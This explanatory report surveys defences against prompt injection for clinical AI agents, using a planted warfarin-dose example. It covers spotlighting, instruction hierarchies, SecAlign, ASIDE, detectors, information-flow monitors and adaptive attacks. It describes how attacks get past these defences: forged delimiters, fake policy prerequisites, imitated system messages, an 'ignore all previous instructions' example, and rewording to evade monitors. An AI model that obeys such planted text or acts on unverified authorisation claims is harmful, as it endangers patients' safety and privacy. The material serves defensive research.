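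In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined about 104 million notes on nearly 2 million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient, with the share rising from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. A different author had written 45.9% of the duplicated text, so almost a quarter of all the words in the notes came from someone other than the note's author.

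Both studies predate the spread of AI drafting tools, which may have reduced copying or only changed its form. The figures show how easily text moves between notes, but they can't be used to estimate how often patients' claims are copied with it, because neither study measured how often clinicians paste in patients' messages.

The warfarin patient's report could lose its label in three ordinary steps. A nurse answering the portal message writes, "Patient reports that cardiology increased warfarin to 7.5 mg." A doctor shortens this in the next note to "warfarin increased to 7.5 mg per cardiology". At the following visit, a colleague copies the medication list, which now reads "warfarin 7.5 mg daily". Each note names its author correctly, but an agent that searches the chart finds two clinicians' notes supporting 7.5 mg and could count them as independent confirmation of the patient's message,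 when both came from it.

FHIR's labels are badly suited to this problem because a record system typically stores a note as one document inside one entry, and a field-level code can mark the whole document but not a sentence in it. HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)*, a guide to the documents that American hospitals exchange, lets the sender name an author for the whole document, a section or a single item such as a medication. That helps label an imported list but not a sentence in the middle of a paragraph.

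Some developers do track smaller passages. One team that Health Samurai mentions stores references to the exact span of source text behind each piece of extracted data. Sam Schifman, a software engineer at Red Hat, said such references belong in Provenance because they would make the entry itself bulky. San Francisco's software could distinguish typed from copied characters in 2016, when the researchers collected the notes. A hospital can therefore keep this history in its own system, even if it sends other hospitals only the finished note.

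### How a summary acquires the doctor's name

A copied sentence can be traced by finding the identical sentence in an earlier note, but an AI summary removes that clue by rewording its sources. For example, "the patient says her cardiologist raised it" and "discharged on 5 mg" may become "warfarin dose recently increased from 5 mg to 7.5 mg". A search for matching text would not connect that sentence to the patient's portal message.

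Under HL7's guide, the summary would carry an AI code, and a full Provenance resource could list everything the model had received. For a patient with a long history, that could be sixty documents. The list would show that the portal message was among them, but not which sentence of the summary relied on it. To learn that, the doctor needs a link from each statement to its source, as in the span references above.

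Products that use several programs in a row, as Epic's do to prepare a visit, make this worse. In the August meeting, Gino Canessa of Microsoft raised a similar case in which a voice agent phones a patient and fills out a questionnaire. He said it would need separate Provenance for the AI that transcribed the call, the AI that extracted the answers and the AI that filled in the form. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide doesn't cover such chains and agreed to add a note saying so. Sussdorff's team handles them by saving the transcript as a separate entry, labelled as dictation, before the next program uses it. This takes more storage but preserves the speaker's words as they were before a language model rephrased them.

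The doctor then signs, which in most record systems means approving the note from a logged-in account and taking responsibility for its contents. This is an important safeguard if the doctor has checked the dose, but if the doctor has only skimmed the summary, the signature gives the patient's claim a clinician's authority without anyone having phoned the cardiologist. Later readers can't tell whether the doctor checked, and the mandatory AI code wouldn't help them because it doesn't record review. A Provenance resource could name the doctor as the summary's verifier, but it wouldn't show how carefully the doctor verified it.

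### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a calculation and not an approval in a record system. To sign a letter *m*, the cardiologist's software computes a hash, *H*(*m*), which is a short fingerprint of the file. It then uses a private key, a secret number that only the cardiologist should control, to turn the hash into a signature *s*. The clinic's software takes the letter it received, *m*′, computes the hash again and runs a test with the cardiologist's public key:

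Verify(public key, *H*(*m*′), *s*) = true or false

If someone changed 5 mg to 7.5 mg along the way, the hash is different and the test fails. An organisation that both sides trust issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the cardiologist.

A successful signature check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true. Identifying the signer depends on the certificate. If the certificate's issuer accepts a shell company as a clinic, the company's signatures will pass every check. If a hospital signs all its documents with one key, the signature identifies the hospital but not the doctor.

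The signature is also easy to lose. It covers the original file, so readers can't use it to verify a scan of the printed letter or a sentence that a doctor pastes into a note. An AI summary of the letter is a separate file and doesn't have the cardiologist's signature.

FHIR can store a signature in a Provenance resource, and a 2020 HL7 draft for exchanges involving insurers requires systems to keep any signature they find there. But one of FHIR's methods for preparing an entry for signing leaves out the meta block, so that systems can add or remove tags without invalidating the signature. The authorship codes are in that block, so a system could remove "patient asserted" from the warfarin message and a signature made this way would still be valid.

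New American rules on signatures mainly concern billing. The law firm Hooper Lundy's summary, *CMS Finalizes Rule Modernizing Electronic Health Care Claims Documentation*, describes a rule that took effect on May 26, 2026 and adopts electronic signature standards for the records that providers send to support insurance claims. Providers and insurers have until May 2028 to comply. The rule should make it harder to send an insurer a forged document, but it doesn't require a cardiologist to sign a letter to another clinic.

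If such a letter does arrive signed, the clinic's software has to verify the signature before the agent reads the text. The agent can't verify it from the words "digitally signed by", because a forger can type them too.

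## Does marking untrusted text inside the prompt protect the agent?

A clinic's software can usually trace the warfarin message to the patient's portal account, even if it can't identify who typed it. The simplest way to use that information is to mark the text as untrusted and rely on the model to treat it that way. Developers have tried this with warnings, special training and changes to the neural network. These methods stop most crude attacks, but attackers who adapted to them have usually got through. They are also designed to stop the agent from following planted instructions, so they don't help it determine whether 7.5 mg is the right dose.

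### Warnings, delimiters and spotlighting

A developer can use the standing instructions to warn the model not to take orders from a document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared such a warning with three stronger methods. Delimiting marks the start and end of the document with symbols. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so that the model can recognise the document's text throughout. Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

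The Microsoft team wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to forget all earlier ones and reply with a single keyword. The table shows each method applied to the warfarin message, along with the team's results for GPT-3.5-Turbo when summarising the documents.

| Method | What the model would receive | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | My cardiologist raised my warfarin to 7.5 mg a day. | Little better than the 60% without a warning |
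| Delimiters | << My cardiologist raised my warfarin to 7.5 mg a day. >> | About half as many |
| Datamarking | My^cardiologist^raised^my^warfarin^to^7.5^mg^a^day. | 3.1% |
| Encoding | A string of letters and digits that begins TXkgY2FyZGlvbG9naXN0 ("My cardiologist") | 0.0% |

An attacker who knows a clinic's delimiters can type the closing delimiter mid-message and write the next sentence as if it came from the clinic. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the software picks *k* symbols from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing the marker, or 1 in 3.2 million for five symbols from a set of 20.

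Encoding the untrusted text makes a forged marker useless, but GPT-3.5-Turbo performed much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, and it sometimes made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. A hospital would still need to test encoding carefully, since misreading one digit of a dose could do as much harm as an attack.

The scoring favoured the defences. An attack succeeded only if the keyword replaced the entire answer, so a normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. By that standard, a good summary containing one planted dose would count as a success for the defence.

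*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that Google tried for email. It inserted a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. The team found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, so the markers may have garbled the attack more than they helped the model recognise whose text it was reading. They could also split a drug name or a dose, and the team checked the effect on quality only for summaries.

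A warning never to obey the marked text also works poorly for portal messages. "Please send a refill" is an instruction, and handling it is the agent's job. If a doctor has asked for the refill, the agent can act on the doctor's request and use the message as information. But if the agent processes incoming messages on its own, the clinic has to make exceptions to the warning, and an attacker can word a message to fit them.

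### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train a model to give some sources less authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that a model should follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the original hierarchy had three levels and that its developers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. It extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

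If the warfarin message is at the lowest level, a model trained this way should refuse an instruction added to it to email the patient's chart to a stranger. More levels might let a hospital rank its own staff above outside clinics and patients, but ranking instructions still wouldn't determine which dose is right.

This training also makes labelling mistakes, such as pasting a patient's message into the doctor's request, more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to trust system and user messages even from ordinary chat logs, where the assistant nearly always follows them.

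### A separate channel for data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method, StruQ, which puts untrusted data in its own type of message. The program that assembles the prompt prevents text in the data from closing that message and opening a more trusted one. The model also needs training to respect the separation.

*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a way to do this with pairs of good and bad answers. In one example of such training data, the user asks for a recipe and the data contains the word "omelette". The training program adds an unrelated question to the data, about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. Training then minimises this quantity:

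loss = −log σ( β log [π(good | *x*) / π₀(good | *x*)] − β log [π(bad | *x*) / π₀(bad | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the full input, including the planted question. π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, compared with the original model.

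During training, SecAlign always placed the planted question at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, that can be the user's real request. A model with this flaw returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the planted questions at the beginning and uses the original model's own answers as training examples. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024.

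| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Successful attacks on the agent (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Successful attacks in simple text tasks (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Successful attacks by a program that used the model's internals to choose words (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

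Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why the defended model completed more agent tasks than the original. The three other models they tested on these tasks showed no such gain.

Another test, in which models had to reword commands without carrying them out, is more relevant to referral letters. The Meta-SecAlign model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. An agent needs the same skill to report that a cardiologist wants another blood test in two weeks, rather than ignoring the request or ordering the test itself.

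The method assumes that the software can already distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Chen and colleagues also didn't test attacks spread over several messages that support each other, which matters for records where staff copy text from note to note.

### Marking every token inside the network

Before processing a token, a model looks up its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, "7.5" has the same embedding in a doctor's order as in a stranger's letter. Segment embeddings, a 2024 method also called ISE, add another list of numbers to each token, which the model learns separately for each role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. Their method takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data:

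(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The software that builds the prompt decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by changing the text. Every token of the warfarin message, including the dose, would have the mark.

Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Averaged across the models, ASIDE cut the success rate of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Segment embeddings made almost no difference on average.

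Linear probes suggest why. With both ASIDE and segment embeddings, a probe could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. ASIDE largely preserved this distinction in later layers, but with segment embeddings the probe's accuracy fell to about the level of a standard model. When the researchers removed the rotation from the embeddings of planted instructions in an ASIDE model, the model followed those instructions almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself made the model less likely to follow them.

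The clinic's own note is also data, so ASIDE would mark it the same way as the portal message. Extra rotations could distinguish staff, patients and outside clinics, but Zverev and colleagues left that to future work. They also tested only single exchanges. If an agent copies the dose into its working notes and reads them back later, it is unclear whether the dose should keep its mark.

### What adaptive attacks did

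Most of these results come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 defences. For most of these defences, the previously reported attack success rate was near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

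In their search attack, a language model proposes many versions of a planted text. A program tries each version on the defended system, scores the results and keeps the best versions for the next round. The team also trained a model to write attacks by reinforcement learning and held a contest with more than 500 people. The table shows the automated attacks on the defences against prompt injection.

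| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Puts data in a separate channel | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data channel | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
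| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Before the search attack, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held existing attacks to success rates as low as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%. One attack that succeeded against sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. In a clinic, an attacker might write that policy requires sending a copy of the chart to an outside address before issuing a refill. Repeating the doctor's request wouldn't help, because the planted step appears to serve it. Attacks on StruQ often imitated system messages within the data channel, which fits the role confusion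 study's finding that models infer authorship partly from style.

Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as using delimiter tokens, so they may have tested the version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Their test is weaker evidence about versions that use random markers or encoding.

They also assumed a well-equipped attacker with many attempts. The program attacking the detectors could use their confidence scores to improve its next attempt. Someone who sends a clinic one forged letter gets no such feedback. But the people in the contest had limited information and feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario. An attacker might also practise on another copy of a commercial product before sending anything to the clinic.

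### Injection figures for 2026 models

VentureBeat describes an Anthropic system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) from February 5, 2026, in which a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, so some test cases seem to have been much harder to attack than others.

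Later models did much better, although on different tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) cites another Anthropic card, which reported that adaptive attacks on coding work succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

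OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 show that instructions planted in data (indirect attacks) remain harder to resist than a user's own attacks (direct attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the model.

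These figures are encouraging, but they don't come from health records, and attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. In the DTap experiment's simulated medical service, where attackers could also tamper with the agent's tools, indirect attacks on the older GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often.

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also notes a relative weakness in the company's broader behaviour tests: the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify, such as "My cardiologist raised the dose". A model can become better at refusing planted commands and still accept an unverified claim that a doctor has approved a change.

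### Detectors that read the text

A detector is a separate program that flags suspicious text or behaviour, so the clinic can add one without retraining its model. Kearns included one in his redesigned medical report application. It calculates a risk score from the text of a hospital visit:

risk = 0.65*S* + 0.35*A* + *L*

*S* measures how closely the text resembles any of 55 known attack phrases, and *A* measures how unusual it is compared with harmless examples. *L* adds at most 0.6 for suspicious keywords. The program caps the total at 1, rejects text scoring 0.70 or more, and logs but allows text scoring between 0.40 and 0.70. A polite refill request contains no suspicious keywords, so the detector would reject it only if the weighted average of *S* and *A* reached 0.70.

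The detector rejected only 2 of the 20 attacks that Kearns placed in visit fields. Both were blunt, and one was a command in capital letters to ignore all previous instructions. The detector missed instructions with split-up words and others worded as physicians' notes. It can account for at most six of the 43 attack trials that succeeded on the old design but failed on the new one. It did protect against careless attackers without rejecting any legitimate request in the accuracy tests.

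MELON checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text's wording. In the warfarin case, it would record the agent's actions during a normal run, then run the model again with a harmless request to summarise what the tools had returned. If the model still tried to send the chart to a stranger, the instruction to do so must have come from the data. Nasr and colleagues bypassed MELON by planting text that instructed any program summarising the file to disregard the instructions above.

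### A detector that reads the model's internal state

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of an attack inside a model doing medical work. They gave 50 real hospital discharge summaries, some with planted instructions, to Gemma-3-27B. A second model converted Gemma's hidden states into plain language. A third model then looked for signs of manipulation in that description and, separately, in Gemma's answer. The third model never received the discharge summary, so the planted text couldn't steer it directly.

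One attack, disguised as a hospital style guide, instructed Gemma to write a reassuring summary that left out diagnoses and medicines. The judge detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the internal description, but in only 2 of 50 from the answer. Two physicians who checked a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of these omissions, so a doctor reading only the summary would be unlikely to notice that a cancer diagnosis was missing.

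The other attack promoted two drugs, one of them the blood pressure medicine nifedipine. When it arrived as a forged system message, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, but the judge caught only seven from the internal description and none from the answer. The most effective attack was therefore also the hardest to detect. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged this attack no more often than clean records (6 in 50 for both).

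False alarms on Gemma were rare, at most 2 in 50 clean text cases. But the judge's instructions described the types of attack used in the experiment, and Hauke and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade it. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states and extra computation for every token of the answer. A hospital that rents a closed model from a vendor couldn't add it without the vendor's help.

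### Ten planted messages in a million

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital system receives a million portal messages, ten of which contain planted text. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent messages would raise about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often people plant text in patient messages.

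The detector would flag about 10,000 innocent messages along with the nine planted ones:

9 / (9 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.0009

Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. At one minute per flag, staff would need about 167 hours to find nine planted messages, and they would probably start dismissing flags long before the end. If the software blocked flagged messages automatically, about 10,000 messages from patients would not get through.

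Even with a better detector, most flags would be false alarms. Hauke and colleagues cite PIShield, a program that reads hidden states directly and had an average false-alarm rate of 0.5% and an average miss rate of 1.4%. At those rates, the hospital would still get about 5,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 500 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine of the million messages.

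The result changes if planted messages are more common or if the hospital checks only messages that could lead to a risky action. The hospital can also send flagged messages to a nurse before the agent reads them, instead of blocking them. But tests with 50 clean records can't show whether a detector raises few enough false alarms to be useful across a million messages.

### Can training ever make the boundary reliable?

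The case for optimism is that models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. On Gray Swan's test, successful attacks fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models, so its tests no longer depend on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but searching for new attacks during training made models meaningfully more robust to the kinds of attack covered. The same approach might work for language models.

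The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more doubtful. In December 2025 it warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. *The Instruction Hierarchy* cites that solution as a precedent. The Centre objected that a language model has no equivalent internal division, because it predicts each token from everything in the prompt. It concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted that month that the problem may never be fully solved.

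Hines and colleagues compare the problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Some callers learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies later moved the controls to a separate channel. StruQ and ASIDE use part of that idea, but the same model still processes both instructions and data, and its training determines how much the data influences it.

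The doubters have the better argument about guarantees because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove that nobody will. The improvement is still valuable, but how much a clinic can rely on it depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A 2% attack success rate after 15 attempts might be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries for a doctor who also reads the chart, but much harder to accept for one that renews prescriptions on its own and lets the same stranger try again every day.

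## Can software outside the model enforce authorship labels?

A clinic can put a check between the agent and its actions, so that planted text can't trigger a forbidden action even if it fools the model. In this technique, called information flow control, a program attaches a trust label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every step and blocks any action that relies on data with too little trust. In simulated offices and banks, this stops nearly all attacks, but the agent often completes considerably fewer tasks. Health records are harder to protect because an agent that prepares refills has to use what outsiders wrote, and a label showing where a dose came from doesn't show whether the dose is right.

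### A label for each item and a rule for combining them

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace part of the idea of enforcing labels outside the model to K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything above it. A reference monitor, a small piece of ordinary software, checks every action before allowing it. Because the monitor contains no language model, persuasive text can't sway its decisions.

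An integrity label shows how far the clinic trusts an item's source. Suppose the clinic uses level 2 for its own staff, level 1 for patients and outside clinics it knows, and level 0 for documents whose sender nobody has confirmed. The labels could come from FHIR's authorship codes or, where those are missing, from the route by which the text arrived. When a program or a model combines items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into a result *z*, the result takes the lowest label among them:

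L(*z*) = min( L(*x*₁), …, L(*x*ₙ) )

Each action *a* has a required level, R(*a*), and runs only if its inputs reach it:

min( L(*x*₁), …, L(*x*ₙ) ) ≥ R(*a*)

The inputs include the values in the order and everything the model had read when it chose the action, because the monitor can't detect which passages influenced the model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule with only two levels, trusted and untrusted.

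A separate confidentiality label lists who may read an item. If the doctor, nurse and patient may read one document, but only the doctor and nurse may read another, then only the doctor and nurse may receive a summary of both. This label would prevent a planted instruction from sending the chart to a stranger, but not from changing the dose.

### The warfarin refill under the rule

Suppose that preparing a refill requires level 2. The agent works through the chart in this order.

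| Step | Label of the item | Lowest label so far |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor asks for a summary, a reply and a refill | 2 | 2 |
| The agent reads the clinic's note, which gives 5 mg | 2 | 2 |
| The agent reads the portal message, which gives 7.5 mg | 1 | 1 |
| The agent reads the scanned letter | 0 | 0 |
| The agent writes the summary | 0 | 0 |
| The agent tries to prepare the refill | Needs 2 | Blocked |

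The monitor blocks a refill at 7.5 mg, as the clinic would want. It also blocks a refill at 5 mg, the clinic's own dose, because the agent chose it after reading the letter. A forger can no longer raise the dose, but can still delay the refill by getting any letter into the chart. If the agent had prepared the refill after reading the clinic's note but before reading the letter, the monitor would have allowed the order, even though the cardiologist may have changed the dose.

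A clinic can reduce these blockages by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, or by passing blocked actions to a person.

### CaMeL writes its plan before reading the chart

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses one model to plan and call tools, and a second model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. The planning model never reads that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls this approach "code-then-execute" because the planning model writes a complete program before any of the data is read. For the warfarin patient, the program might look like this.

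```
note    = read_clinic_note(patient)
message = read_portal_message(patient)
dose    = reader("Find the current warfarin dose", note)
reply   = reader("Draft an answer to this message", message)
prepare_refill("warfarin", dose)
save_draft(reply)
```

Here `reader` is the model without tools. An interpreter runs the program line by line and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. The portal message can't add a step, because the program is already written. The dose in the refill comes only from the clinic's note, so the refill passes the check. If the planner had told `reader` to find the dose in the message instead, the dose would have carried the patient's tag, and the clinic's policy could have blocked the refill.

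CaMeL's weakness is that its plan can't respond to what the chart contains. A doctor who read the message would look for the cardiologist's letter next, and phone the cardiologist if there wasn't one. CaMeL's planner can't add those steps in response to the message, because the mention of a cardiologist never reaches it.

Most of the results for these systems come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in a simulated workspace, travel service, bank and Slack messaging account. According to CaMeL's own figures, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

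In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) later reran CaMeL with GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but CaMeL completed only 38.0% of tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. CaMeL's own tests, which reported much higher completion rates, used o3, a model trained to reason at length, and in the rerun no person was available to approve blocked actions. Hempel and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. The security result held up in both tests, but the amount of useful work differed greatly, so a clinic would have to measure that with its own model and tasks.

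### FIDES hides text and asks narrow questions about it

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent change its plan during a task. The software checks each tool result before the planning model receives it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If part of the result has a lower label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that part in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner might receive the date of the portal message but not its text.

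The planner can then pass the hidden text to a tool without reading it, or read it and accept the lower label for the rest of the task. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack, so a clinic's policy could let it influence an action.

A short answer, such as yes or no, has no room for a planted instruction, but it can still be false. Short answers work well for "Does the patient ask for a refill?" but badly for "Has the cardiologist raised the dose to 7.5 mg?", where a false yes could lead directly to a wrong refill.

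On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off. With the checks on, the researchers counted no real successes. They had marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the labels were guaranteed to be right, an advantage a hospital wouldn't have. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

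| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text let the agent complete some of the lost tasks in every category except travel, where many tools were allowed to run on untrusted data anyway. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks the rule is meant to block. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and acting on a referral letter is the same kind of task.

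In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged by the amount and never opened the description, so its label stayed high and the password change succeeded. An agent can always keep its label high by not reading outsiders' text, but in a clinic it could then miss a new allergy mentioned in that part of a health record.

When an action needs a person's consent, the person can approve either the action or the data behind it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks. The person could approve each of the ten actions, or endorse the email once, after which the agent treats it as trusted. Their system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the labels and lets it request endorsement. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to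 1.9.

They also object to comparing these systems with an agent that acts freely, since real agents usually ask before doing anything important. That is a fair point about clinics, where a clinician already approves nearly everything. If the software can show that some actions rest only on staff text, the clinician has more time to review the others. But endorsement covers the whole portal message, so a nurse who endorses it because the patient really does need a refill also endorses the 7.5 mg in it.

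### Kairos holds doubtful actions

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to rebuild the agent. Hempel and colleagues instead run an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine, and their monitor, Kairos, checks every file change and network request that leaves it. This could suit a hospital that rents a closed product from a vendor, if the vendor allowed it. For each action, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

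- **refuse**, if one of the operator's rules forbids the action
- **release**, if the values that steer the action come from trusted sources and its data may go to that destination
- **defer**, in every other case

Only the values that steer an action need a trusted source. An email may quote an untrusted document as long as the recipient's address is trusted. For a refill, the clinic would presumably list the patient, the drug and the dose as the values that need a trusted source.

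If the agent enters 7.5 mg from the portal message, Kairos defers the order. The agent keeps working with a provisional copy of the changed files, while the real ones stay as they were. A person or another language model then decides whether to release the order, using the original request, the agent's steps so far and the origin of each value. A doctor reviewing the order would see that the dose came from the patient, which an ordinary refill screen might omit. A language model reviewing it has to read the patient's message, so the message could persuade it too.

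The table gives results for AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, where a second copy of GPT-4.1 decided the deferred actions. Another system, Progent, checks each tool call against rules that a language model derives from the task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

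When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, about the same share of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The labels therefore provided the security, and the second model let the agent complete more tasks. It increased token use by 17.7% without an attack and by 33.6% with one.

When an attacker could rewrite each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that got past Kairos exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as "Make the changes in the cardiologist's letter." Holding actions also lowered completion rates on longer, open-ended tasks. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate under attack, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

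The Kairos monitor trusts a value if the same value, ignoring capitals and spaces, appears in something the agent has read from a trusted source. This check works poorly for numbers in health records. If the clinic's own medication list includes 7.5 mg of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, the monitor could match that dose and let through a planted 7.5 mg of warfarin. A clinic would have to make the monitor match the drug and dose together.

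### AGATE checks the approval and the source separately

A forger could plant an approval instead of a dose, for instance a line in an uploaded letter stating that the clinic has agreed to refill warfarin at whatever dose the patient reports. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that separates the question of who authorised an action from the question of where its data came from.

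In AGATE, authority can come only from the operator's settings or from a real approval event in the software that runs the agent. By default, an approval covers one exact request for 30 minutes and at most three uses, so a refill with a different dose would need a new approval. In one test, an agent had to process two refunds if a standing authorisation existed, and an attacker had written a false authorisation into the agent's memory file. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, AGATE denied the refund. If the operator had already given the agent general permission to issue refunds, this check would have let the request through, leaving only the check on the data's source. A clinic whose agent has standing permission to prepare refills would also have only the source check to rely on.

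AGATE checks where the data in an outgoing request came from by comparing the request's text with fragments of text the agent has read. Rewording the request can defeat this check. In a simulated mailbox task, AGATE blocked a permanent deletion because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the parameters and the next request got through. A refill request for "one and a half 5 mg tablets" specifies the same dose as the portal message but shares few of its characters.

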